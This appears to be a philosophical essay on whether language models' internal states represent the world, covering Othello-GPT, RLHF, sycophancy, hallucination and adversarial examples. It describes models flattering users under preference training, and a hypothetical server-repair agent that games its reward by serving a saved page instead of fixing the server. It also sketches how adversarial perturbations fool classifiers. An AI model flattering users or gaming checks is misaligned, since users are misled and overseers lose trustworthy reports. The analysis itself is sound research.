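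Grindrod agrees that our own links to things are often indirect in the same way. Williams, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, is more doubtful, because people often use words when the things they refer to are absent, past or fictional. The word "coconut" in a text is poor evidence that a coconut was near the writer. But text can more easily carry information about lasting facts. Most people who write about Poland's capital have Warsaw in mind, wherever they are.

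Goldstein and Levinstein cite probes as evidence that models carry information about the world. A probe is a simple program that researchers train to read some fact from a model's activations. It can show that the information is there, but Word2Vec's embeddings also carry information about dogs, since dogs do bark. So the second condition matters more, and Coelho Mollo and Millière call the first the easy part.

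### Tracking the world as a means of prediction

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish proximate functions from ultimate ones to show how pretraining could meet the second condition. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token. Its ultimate functions are the broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens, which could include describing the world accurately. A heart also has more than one function, since it pumps blood and thereby keeps the animal alive. Likewise, a state that helps to predict words can also have a function that involves the world.

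However, hearts have the function of keeping animals alive because survival affected whether there would be more hearts. Truth has no such effect in pretraining, because if an author wrote something false, a model lowers its loss by predicting the false sentence. So accuracy about the world doesn't seem to be an end that prediction served during pretraining. It is more promising to treat tracking the world as a *means* of predicting text, just as the opening of the heart's valves is a means of pumping blood.

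For example, suppose a river has a gate. Every hour, a machine is supposed to print "up" if the gate is shut and the water is rising, and "down" if the gate is open and the water is falling, but it prints the wrong word 20% of the time. The gate stays in the same position from one hour to the next 95% of the time. A network learns to predict the next word from the printout alone.

After "up, up, up, down", there is still a 75% chance that the gate is shut, because the last word may well be a misprint. The best prediction for the next word is therefore "up", with a probability of about 63%. Here, a state that estimated whether the gate was shut would help the network predict the next word better than a state that merely matched the last one. Gradient descent would therefore tend to favour weights that produce such an estimate, even though the word "gate" never appears in the text.

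It would be natural to say that this state represents the gate. One could also say that it represents a complicated pattern in the last few words, since the network computes it only from those words, just as one could say that the frog's signal is about dark specks because only light from specks reaches its eye. The theories disagree here as they do about the frog. On a theory like Neander's, the state probably represents the pattern that the network responds to. On Millikan's, it represents the gate, because the later layers succeeded as a result of the gate usually staying shut.

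Writers who make mistakes are like the machine that misprints. If some of them say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but what they write about embassies and parliament fits Canberra, a model may predict the text as a whole better by tracking the real capital. But if all writers made the same mistake in everything they wrote, the model would predict best by tracking the mistake.

A later version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* gives a reason to expect states like the gate estimate in real language models. The same situation can be described in many ways. A model that had to answer questions about 200 capitals in 50 wordings could store 10,000 answers, or store 200 capitals and learn to recognise 50 wordings. The second method takes much less capacity, so training should favour states that track what the different wordings have in common. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have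 Semantics?*, similarly argues that language models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they need some other way to predict what comes next.

This is a good argument against the idea that models only store sequences of words, but it doesn't show that the stored items are about countries. We could describe the 200 items as facts about capitals or as pairs of words, such as "Poland" and "Warsaw", and they would take up the same space either way.

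Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can gain new functions from its prompt. They describe an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples of colour words with the matching numerical codes for screen colours, then asked for the codes of colours it hadn't been shown. The model did well, and Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that during such a task a model in effect optimises its activations for a goal that involves the world. But the weights don't change during the task, and the success of earlier activations doesn't explain why similar ones occur later. The activations seem better described as having derived functions, as a new bee dance does, provided that training gave the weights the function of producing activations that suit the examples in a prompt.

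### A model trained on Othello games

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. Othello is a board game in which players place discs on a grid. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change sides. The researchers trained the model only to predict the next move in lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

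Probes showed that the model's activations carried information about the whole board. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the model encoded each square from the point of view of the player about to move, as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Each of these three states corresponded to a direction in activation space.

Nanda's team then changed the activations to see whether the model used this information. Suppose square E4 is mine, D4 is yours and C4 is empty. I can play at C4 because that traps the disc on D4. If the researchers push the activations for D4 from "yours" to "mine", that row no longer has a disc to trap, so C4 should stop being a legal move unless it traps a disc along another line. In their experiments, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

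This goes well beyond Word2Vec. The state of the square D4 depends on the whole game so far, since later moves can flip the disc several times, and the encoding affects which moves the model predicts. Training also rewarded predicting legal moves. So it is plausible that these activations have the function of tracking the board, and that they help with prediction by tracking it.

It is less clear that Othello-GPT shows how a text-trained model could represent things outside text. The list of moves completely determines the board, as if the machine by the river never misprinted. Unlike a writer's claims about Poland, a correct list of moves can't be wrong about where the discs are. The game on paper and the discs on the table would differ only if someone recorded a game badly. If a player moved to F6 and the scorekeeper wrote E6, the model's encoding would fit the game on paper but not the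 discs. Training rewarded predicting recorded moves, and nobody need have played those games on a real board, so the game on paper seems the better candidate for the encoding's content.

Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to produce states about the world only in limited domains, because ordinary text lacks Othello's fixed set of pieces and strict rules. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), argues that language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies. In a post about the paper, they say that they hold the claim about pretraining "more tentatively" than the one about fine-tuning, and find it most plausible for domains like board games.

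### Similar structures in models and the world

For ordinary language models, much of the evidence is that their activations are arranged similarly to things in the world. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that words for similar colours produced somewhat similar activations in three text-trained models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to predict the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of other models. Søgaard adds that embeddings from different languages are arranged so similarly that researchers can match words to their translations without a dictionary.

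But people's use of colour words also reflects how colours look, and speakers of different languages write about the same kinds of things. As Williams points out, a model might use only the statistics of text, which happen to be arranged like the world. The model's similarity to the world would then be a side effect.

Williams applies two tests based on Shea's account of exploited correspondence. One is whether the model's later processing depends on the relation between its internal states. An experiment by Jack Merullo and colleagues suggests that it sometimes does. They found that a language model got from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a certain vector to its activations. When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", it often moved towards "Beijing". The method had no effect in 37% of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism.

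The other test is whether the correspondence with the world helps to explain the model's success at its task, so we need to know what the task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. The table extends the example to four situations, with a frozen model that always answers "Warsaw".

| Situation | What most people write | If the state is about words | If the state is about Poland |
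|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw is the capital, and people know it | Warsaw | Correct | Correct |
| Kraków is the capital, but few people know it | Warsaw | Correct | Wrong |
| Kraków is the capital, and people know it | Kraków | Wrong | Wrong |
| Warsaw is the capital, but people think it is Kraków | Kraków | Wrong | Correct |

The model behaves the same way in all four situations, so we can't tell from its answers which column is right. Williams looks at its training history instead. Pretraining reinforced probable continuations whether or not they were true, so Williams concludes that a model with only pretraining has the task of predicting text. By that standard, "Warsaw" is still a success in the second situation.

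But this conclusion is about the whole model, and Williams allows that an internal step could still track the world as a means of prediction. For example, to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, a model might first work out the real capital and then change it to what that person would write. In the second situation, a state about the real capital would be false even though the prediction succeeded, much as the monkey with a false belief about the stream still found water.

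### What experiment would separate the readings

Williams proposes changing the arrangement of a model's activations in two ways. One change would bring it closer to the real pairs of countries and capitals, and the other would bring it closer to the pairs of words that occur together most often. These pairs differ for countries like Australia and Nigeria, whose names probably occur more often with "Sydney" and "Lagos" than with "Canberra" and "Abuja". If the first change improved the model's text predictions more than the second, the model would probably be using the arrangement's correspondence with the world.

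In 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to find directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. Then they moved the activations for a city towards or away from its real position and asked the models which country the city was in. Moving the activations away made the answers much worse, while moving them closer helped only slightly.

Williams identifies two gaps in this evidence. The models had only been pretrained, so the researchers should have measured how well the models predicted text, not how often they gave the true answer. The researchers also didn't compare the effect of real locations with the effect of word statistics. Until someone does, the experiment supports the claim that the models use something like a map, but not the claim that the map represents the Earth rather than patterns in writing about it.

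Even if activations that fit the real capital of Australia clearly improved predictions, a defender of the text reading could reply that the model tracks more detailed statistics of the text, such as which city's name appears in texts that mention both Australia and embassies. With enough detail, these statistics include every trace that the capital has left in the text.

A better test would build on the river example. Researchers could write a program that simulates many hidden gates and prints unreliable reports about them in several formats, such as water levels, complaints from boat owners and repair bills. They could then train a network on the reports and look for a state that tracks one gate. If changing that state altered the predictions in every format the way moving the gate would alter the reports, then the fact that the state tracks the gate would be a single explanation of why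 the state is useful. A list of statistics for each format would describe the same successes without explaining why they occur together. On Shea's account, which ties content to what best explains success, this would be good evidence that the state represents the gate.

No experiment on the network alone could show that the gate is real. If a novelist had invented the gate and written all the reports consistently, training on them could produce the same weights. On a historical theory, the state represents a real gate only if a real gate helped cause the reports, so we would have to find out where the reports came from.

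## What training on ratings and checked answers adds

Pretraining rewards a model just as much for predicting a false sentence as for predicting a true one. Post-training can change this by rewarding answers for being true, so Coelho Mollo and Millière use it for their most straightforward argument that models have internal states about the world. The strength of that argument depends on what determines the reward.

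### From ratings to a reward

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually follows a round of training on sample instructions and good responses, and it has four steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. People say which answer they prefer.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).
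4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour.

Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and uses people's choices to change the probabilities of the answers. A reward model is only a stand-in for what the engineers want. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that a reward model learns to predict preferences, which isn't the same as learning what would make a good language model.

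Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine using DPO with judges who rank answers only by how truthful they are. Training then strengthens the internal states that help the model give true answers by carrying information about the relevant facts. So those states acquire the function of carrying that information. They can have this function even if the model still makes mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same is true of ratings of helpfulness, since a helpful recipe has to work in a real kitchen.

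Grindrod finds it implausible that a "relatively marginal procedure" could determine whether a model has meaningful states, when models with only pretraining are already so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate, since simple animals have states with content and a complex system might perform impressively without them. A little extra training could therefore add a new standard of correctness.

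That is a fair reply, but a little extra training may also leave most states unchanged. Suppose pretraining produced a pattern that leads from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and training on ratings never changed it. The pattern has a new function only if the ratings help to explain why it is still there. The penalty in step 4 makes this hard to establish, because it preserves the model's original behaviour whether or not anyone rewarded it.

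### Truth, belief or approval

Judges can rank answers only by what they believe is true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning (further training after pretraining) redirects a model's representations towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply text and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

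When the raters are right, their beliefs fit the facts, so we need a case in which they are wrong. Suppose someone asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. One answer is "Yes, it's the only human structure you can see from there." The other is "Probably not, because it's too narrow." The confident answer is false, but 70 of 100 raters prefer it. By the formula in step 3, its score will be higher than the other answer's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

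Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what optimisation does with such a gap. In the ideal case, an answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × score)

where β (beta) measures how strongly training pursues the reward. In our example, each unit of β multiplies the odds of the false answer by 7/3.

| Chance of the false answer before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 2 | After training, β = 4 |
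|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 97% |
| 20% | 37% | 58% | 88% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 23% |

With strong optimisation, an undecided model ends up giving the false answer almost every time, although 30 raters preferred the true one. A model that already had the true answer changes much less, unless the optimisation is strong.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the true answer fulfils the function, and training happened to reward a mistake. If the function is instead to match human beliefs, the false answer fulfils it, provided the raters believe it. But the raters may have preferred the false answer only because it sounded confident. It would then match neither the facts nor their beliefs, and we could say only that they approved of it.

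The raters' reason also affects what the model's internal states come to represent. Suppose the raters like confidence but also care about truth, and choose a true answer over an equally confident false one 80% of the time. If the two preferences add up, the raters will choose a confident true answer over a hesitant true one about 90% of the time. If a model starts out equally likely to give a confident truth, a confident falsehood, a hesitant truth or a hesitant falsehood, training with β at 1 raises its share of true answers from 50% to 80% and its share of confident answers from 50% to about 90%. A state that helps the model find the truth is therefore still useful, even though the raters prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth.

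The result is different if the raters believe the myth. Suppose they judge answers to 1,000 questions and favour the false answer to 100 of them. If those 100 are random mistakes, the model can't predict them and does best by tracking the truth. If they are all popular myths, the model can learn from its training text which myths people believe, and give the answer raters favour on all 1,000. Training then favours a state that tracks what people think. So the claim that fine-tuning redirects representation towards human beliefs seems right only where people's errors are predictable. Raters who look up the answers would make fewer predictable errors for the model to learn.

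As with the tumour detector, Shea's account gives the model two tasks. Feedback set the task of winning approval, and the designers presumably set the task of telling the truth. The confident answer about the Great Wall wins approval but is false.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training selects among internal states but argues that the model gets its connection to the world from the raters. Natural selection shaped a frog's internal states through its ancestors' own success or failure at catching flies. In RLHF, by contrast, the model receives only a number from a rater who has compared a piece of text with her own beliefs.

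However, a numerical rating can be enough. Dretske's rat learns about the light because the food depends on it, even though a food pellet doesn't describe the light. Likewise, if thousands of ratings depend on the facts because the raters know them, the facts help to explain the model's weights.

Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model trained on Earth to Mars. The settlers soon use "outside" differently because going outside is now deadly, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. Cojocariu concludes that the model tracks text about a world rather than the world itself. A teleosemanticist could answer that a frog in a room full of flying pellets also keeps snapping. The frog's signals are wrong there because it evolved elsewhere, and the model's advice may likewise be wrong on Mars because it was trained on Earth.

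Cojocariu's better point is that a text-only model deals with prompts during RLHF, not with the things the prompts are about. Shepherds' approval shaped sheepdogs, but the dogs had to deal with actual sheep. The model's answer about the Great Wall has no effect on the wall or on the input the model receives about it.

### What the evidence on sycophancy suggests

If training rewards approval, we might expect models to tell people what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Shapira and colleagues define as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o and withdrew it within four days, after users noticed that it agreed with them even when they were obviously wrong. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term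 preference signals. In their own experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this predicted whether optimisation would make a model more sycophantic.

But preference training may not be the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared several families of models at successive stages of training. Models with only pretraining often gave in to users who pushed them towards wrong answers to maths and medical questions. Models became much more likely to validate the user and avoid direct answers during training on sample responses, before any preference stage. Across all the tests, preference training raised sycophancy modestly at most.

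Data on people's choices are also mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. These results fit the raters who like confidence but also care about truth better than raters who simply want flattery.

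A model can become sycophantic even when nobody has rewarded agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often models dropped correct answers when challenged, using 1,000 factual questions and 11 forms of challenge, such as telling the model to admit its mistake. Preference data on neutral subjects could pass on sycophancy, depending on which other model had generated the data. Sycophancy acquired this way seems to be a by-product of something else that training favoured, like the noise of the heart. A habit that comes from pretraining and survives only because of the penalty in step 4 hasn't gained a function from the ratings either.

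Sycophancy also doesn't show that a model's internal states are about what people think. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped. A stated wrong opinion still changes some of these answers, and in all three models several rounds of pressure changed more of them than a single opinion did. The model has the information it needs to answer correctly, so it may have a state that correctly represents the fact even when its output follows the user.

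### Answers that no person judges

For code and mathematics, engineers can replace the rater with an automatic check. Suppose a model has to write a program that says whether a year is a leap year. The full rule is that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years not divisible by 400. If all the tests use years between 1901 and 2099, a program that checks only for divisibility by 4 will pass them all. That program gives the wrong answer for 1900 and 2100, but this training would not favour the full rule over the shortcut.

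Unlike ratings, test results depend partly on what a program does when it runs, whatever anyone thinks of it. If the model has a state that tracks whether a loop will ever stop, and the state is wrong, the program may hang and fail the test. So training can give this state a function that concerns the program's actual behaviour. The calendar affects the results less directly, because a person supplied the expected answers. If she had listed 2100 as a leap year, a program using the full leap-year rule would have failed, so the model still depends on someone's beliefs about the calendar.

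When a check rewards the wrong answers, a selected-effect function will depend on what the check actually rewarded, because the training history is the same whether or not the engineers meant to write that check. Shapira and colleagues say we should regard such cases as failures of specification, which is how they look from the designers' side.

Proof checkers are more reliable. They accept a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so satisfying a checker that has no faults is the same as giving a valid proof. But someone can still make errors when translating the problem into the checker's language. If the translation includes assumptions that contradict each other, anything follows from them, and the checker will accept a proof that establishes nothing about the original problem. Training with a proof checker therefore gives a model good feedback about whether one statement follows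 from others, but not about whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

Agents that use tools can get feedback from the things they act on. For example, an agent might be trained to repair web servers by running commands, reading the results, and getting a reward if the web page loads at the end. An internal state that tracks whether the server is running determines whether the agent restarts it. If that state is wrong, the page won't load. The server's actual condition affects both what the agent reads and whether it gets the reward, so the agent deals with the server as the sheepdog deals with sheep.

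Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a simpler example, a 2020 study by Hill and colleagues. An agent in a three-dimensional virtual world saw unfamiliar objects and received their names, such as "dax". It then received rewards for carrying out instructions like picking up the dax. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent learned to represent the virtual objects. In their 2026 post, they add recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, body positions and actions. Some of these models' states persist because they help choose actions that have the right results. By contrast, a ready-made language model that only sends commands to a robot gains no new functions, because the robot's successes never shaped the model's states. The same should hold for a model that has tools but never trained with them.

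An agent can also satisfy the check without doing the job. The server agent might leave the server broken and put up a saved copy of the page. It would then have done what training rewarded, and its function might be only to make the page load, though that doesn't settle whether this is also its goal. But its internal state about the server could still be correct, and the agent may have needed that state to recognize that it needed a trick. So a reward from a checker doesn't make every internal state represent the checker, just as a loss that measures agreement with labels doesn't make every unit represent labels.

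However, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models could have partly or fully "alien" contents, which don't match our own categories. For example, the server agent might have a single state that represents anything that stops the page from loading, including stopped servers, full disks and broken cables. Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask whether contents belong to the language model, to the whole system of tools and memory, or to something in between. On a historical theory, the language model's states get their functions directly if training changed only that model, while a note the agent saves to a file can have a derived function.

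Tools give the server agent contact with the things its states are supposed to track. That probably wouldn't satisfy Cojocariu, who holds that a connection to the world begins with an organism's own experience and concerns, and that a frog's mistakes matter because they can kill it. The agent has nothing comparable at stake, and no check or tool could change that, but teleosemantics doesn't require such stakes.

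### What a prompt can add

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a prompt can give a model's states functions, but these would last only for that task, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Cojocariu replies that this case is even more clearly confined to language than pretraining or RLHF. When a prompt contains only worked examples, as in the colour-code experiment, derived functions seem to explain the case well enough.

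An agent's own results are different because they can help explain what it does next. Suppose an agent has to import 40 files, and the first import fails because the dates have the month first. The agent puts the day first, the import succeeds, and it does the same for the other files. The early success helps explain why the agent keeps putting the day first, much as food explains why a rat keeps pressing a lever.

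Even here, the state that makes the agent put the day first may have a derived function from the start. It can also be wrong the first time, for instance if the agent misreads which number in a date is the day. A temporary function adds something only after the agent's own results have begun to keep a state in use.

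## Adversarial examples and hallucinations as misrepresentations

When a classifier takes a horse for a dog, we say that it made an error, whatever the cause. If content depends on functions, at least three different things could have gone wrong:

- The mechanism works, but the state it produces is false. For example, the classifier gets a sharp photograph of a wolf, and the dog unit responds.
- Conditions are not Normal. For example, frost on the camera lens blurs a horse, and the dog unit responds.
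- The mechanism is damaged. For example, a disk fault changes one of the weights, and the dog unit responds to everything.

Millikan would say that a Normal condition is missing in the wolf case too, because the later layers usually succeeded when there was a dog. In the list, "conditions" covers only what the network needs to produce the right state, such as a clear view.

Damage and bad conditions don't always cause misrepresentation. If a unit that represents dogs is stuck on, it is still correct whenever there happens to be a dog. A misrepresentation also doesn't show that anything is broken.

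In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) discuss car headlights that come on when a sensor detects low light. If a leaf covers the sensor at noon, the lights come on although every part works. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that such signals can fail but deny that they can be false, because adding a function to a correlation doesn't produce a truth condition. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's theory doesn't build content from correlations. A correlation holds across many cases, whereas the receiver's function determines what each signal is supposed to correspond to. Their reply is convincing for headlights, whose function is obvious, but it is often unclear what a network's state is supposed to correspond to, and images designed to fool networks make this problem worse.

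### How a small change can flip a label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a well-known case in which a network labelled a picture "panda", then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after researchers made changes to the pixels that people could not see.

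Attackers usually find such changes with the same mathematics used to train networks, but they keep the weights fixed and move each pixel in the direction that makes the wrong label more likely.

Suppose a network's score for "gibbon" is a sum over 10,000 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. An attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers the others by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.0002 to the score, but together they add 2, enough to turn a score of −1 into 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02. A deep network is more complicated than one sum, but Buckner explains that many of its steps are close enough to linear for small changes to build up through the layers.

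Attacks also work on physical objects. For example, stickers on a stop sign made a recognition system classify it as a yield sign. A picture that fools one network often fools others, which may give it the same wrong label. That would be surprising if each network had its own random flaws.

### Learning from what people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks share these weaknesses because they learn the same real patterns in the data. They define a feature f as a function that assigns a number to each picture x. Let the label y be 1 for dogs and −1 for everything else. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, and robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture. Suppose a faint texture measures 0.1 in pictures of dogs and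 −0.1 in other pictures. If an attacker can shift this value by 0.2 in either direction, the texture is useful but not robust.

Their main experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from:

1. They trained a network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.
2. They changed each picture slightly until this network gave it a new label. A picture of a cat might now come out as "dog".
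3. They gave the picture the new label, although it still looked like a cat.
4. They trained a new network on these altered pictures alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

In one version, the new labels were random. In another, every picture of a given class got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what people can see in the pictures would learn to give the wrong answer. The table shows how often the networks correctly classified ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet.

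| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, one wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The new networks had learned to recognise ordinary dogs from pictures that looked like cats and trucks but were labelled "dog". The tiny changes must therefore have contained something that also correlates with dogs in ordinary pictures.

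Eric Wallace objected that this is a form of distillation, because the new labels came from a network trained on correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues agreed but replied that only non-robust features could have passed from one network to the other. They also acknowledged that some adversarial examples may have other causes.

### Right about the texture, wrong about the dog

Suppose training connected a unit to the label "dog" because the unit tracked the faint texture. An attacker then adds the texture to a picture of a cat, and the network labels the picture "dog". The theories divide as they did over the plaster dog. For Neander, the unit correctly represents the texture, which is in the picture, so the first error is the label. For Millikan and Papineau, the unit is probably wrong too, because the picture contains no dog.

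The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case that Dretske discussed. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet near them can lead them upwards to their deaths. We could say that the bacteria's magnets misrepresent where the sediment is, or that they correctly represent the direction of the local magnetic field. An attacker who adds dog texture to an image of a cat is like the person holding the bar magnet.

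Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts the label equally well. That people can't see the texture is therefore no reason to treat the texture unit differently from a unit that responds to ears. If the texture unit represents a texture, then the ear unit represents ears, and if the ear unit represents dogs, the texture unit probably does too.

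Buckner thinks it may be a mistake to assume that these features are either real patterns or noise. They could be artefacts, meaning patterns that come partly from the way a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was, but there was no flare in the scene. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a visual migraine. He had these migraines nowhere else in Germany, so they perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest, but they weren't a feature of the forest.

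The migraine example shows that something can predict a thing without representing it. The migraines' correlation with the forest played no part in why they persisted, so on a teleosemantic theory they don't represent the forest. If a network's training had preserved an artefact because it helped to identify dogs, the artefact could represent dogs, even though nothing in the picture resembles the artefact.

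Buckner doesn't dismiss features just because people can't recognise them. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see differences in plumage that most humans can't. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) suggests that the tumour detector could likewise be using a pattern in the scans that no radiologist has noticed.

Buckner also says that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial picture depicts, because its only purpose is to make people and networks disagree. That seems right for the meaningless patterns that some attackers generate from scratch. But the altered panda picture began as a photograph of a panda, so if training gave the label the function of matching what was in front of the camera, "gibbon" is false regardless of what the attacker wanted.

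### Different causes, different failures

Later research suggests that adversarial examples don't all involve the same failure. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, distinguish pictures that exploit useful features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one set of weights. They made some pictures that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way from different random starts. They then applied the same kinds of random cropping, flipping, rotation and recolouring used in training. Ordinary adversarial pictures kept the false label 95% of the time. Pictures that fooled only one network kept it 4% of the time, and 86% returned to the correct label.

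If a bug activates the texture unit, the unit is wrong on both readings, because neither the texture nor a dog is there. Its response is a side effect of the weights and never helped in training. Crawford and colleagues think real cases probably fall on a spectrum between the two types.

Another possible cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments that support this explanation for at least some adversarial examples. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), ordinary pictures activate few features at once, which keeps the interference between them small, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. If so, having few active features is a Normal condition for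 the later layers, and the attack removes it.

But some of these errors occur in ordinary conditions. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test pictures on which standard networks do worse than networks trained to resist attacks, and traces the errors to non-robust features. A cat that happens to have dog texture is like the wolf. The network is working as usual in familiar conditions and still gets the wrong answer.

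*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful and tests them across different ways of learning. *Natural Jammers* summarises the objection as being that these features are shortcuts that help only in supervised training, where a network learns from labels. This is a good reason not to call them part of the data's inherent structure. But it doesn't show that a supervised network's units lack the function of tracking them. A function needs only to have been useful in the history that produced it, so a frog's sensitivity to dark specks can have a function even though it wouldn't help a cow.

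Changing a network's training history can also change its functions. In adversarial training, engineers alter pictures to fool the network as it learns, and train it on those pictures. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that such networks drop non-robust features, and suggests they do so partly because each feature an attacker can flip raises the loss. The altered pictures are then among the conditions that shaped the network, so a later mistake on a similar picture is more like the wolf case than the frosty lens case.

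### Why a language model makes up a birthday

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead to errors like this even if every sentence in the training text were true. Suppose the text never gives a certain woman's birthday. A date nearly always follows the words "Her birthday is", so a model that has no information about which date is correct predicts best by giving each one a probability of about 1/365. A date picked using these probabilities will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. A model that always output "I don't know" would avoid the error, but it would be bad at predicting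 text.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also proves a more general result, which relates how often a model produces errors to how often it misjudges statements. Suppose we use the model's probabilities to sort statements into valid ones and errors, when half of the statements are valid and half are random errors. Under the conditions of the proof, the model produces errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges these statements. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appear only once in the training text estimates how much the model hasn't seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

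If a pretrained model's function is to predict text, it may still be performing that function when it makes up a birthday. It gave reasonable probabilities to the possible dates, and the falsehood appeared only when the program picked one. The sentence is still false, because its words have their usual English meanings. But the model may have no false internal state, only one that correctly represents that a date comes next.

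*Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier mathematical framework, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, that defines facts as the statements found in the range of documents the training text came from. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates when it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. By this standard the invented birthday is an error, although the model predicted the text as well as it could. So even someone who thinks that pretrained models represent only text has to say whether a model errs when it gives an unlikely continuation or when it states something the documents don't.

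Other hallucinations have different causes. Kalai and colleagues mention false claims copied from training text and prompts unlike anything the model was trained on, which resemble the frosty lens. In another case, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. It receives the word as D, EEP, SEE and K, so the individual letters aren't directly available to it. A related model that spelled the word out first gave the right answer.

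### When guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular tests they examined in 2025, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right. If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0, guessing scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so "I don't know" is the better response. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. Answering then scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

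| Chance of being right | Average score for answering, errors cost 0 | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −7 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −3 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If engineers use these scores as rewards, the first system favours a model that always answers, and the others favour a model that answers only when it is confident enough. If they use the scores only to compare finished models, the scores influence which models people keep and what they train next.

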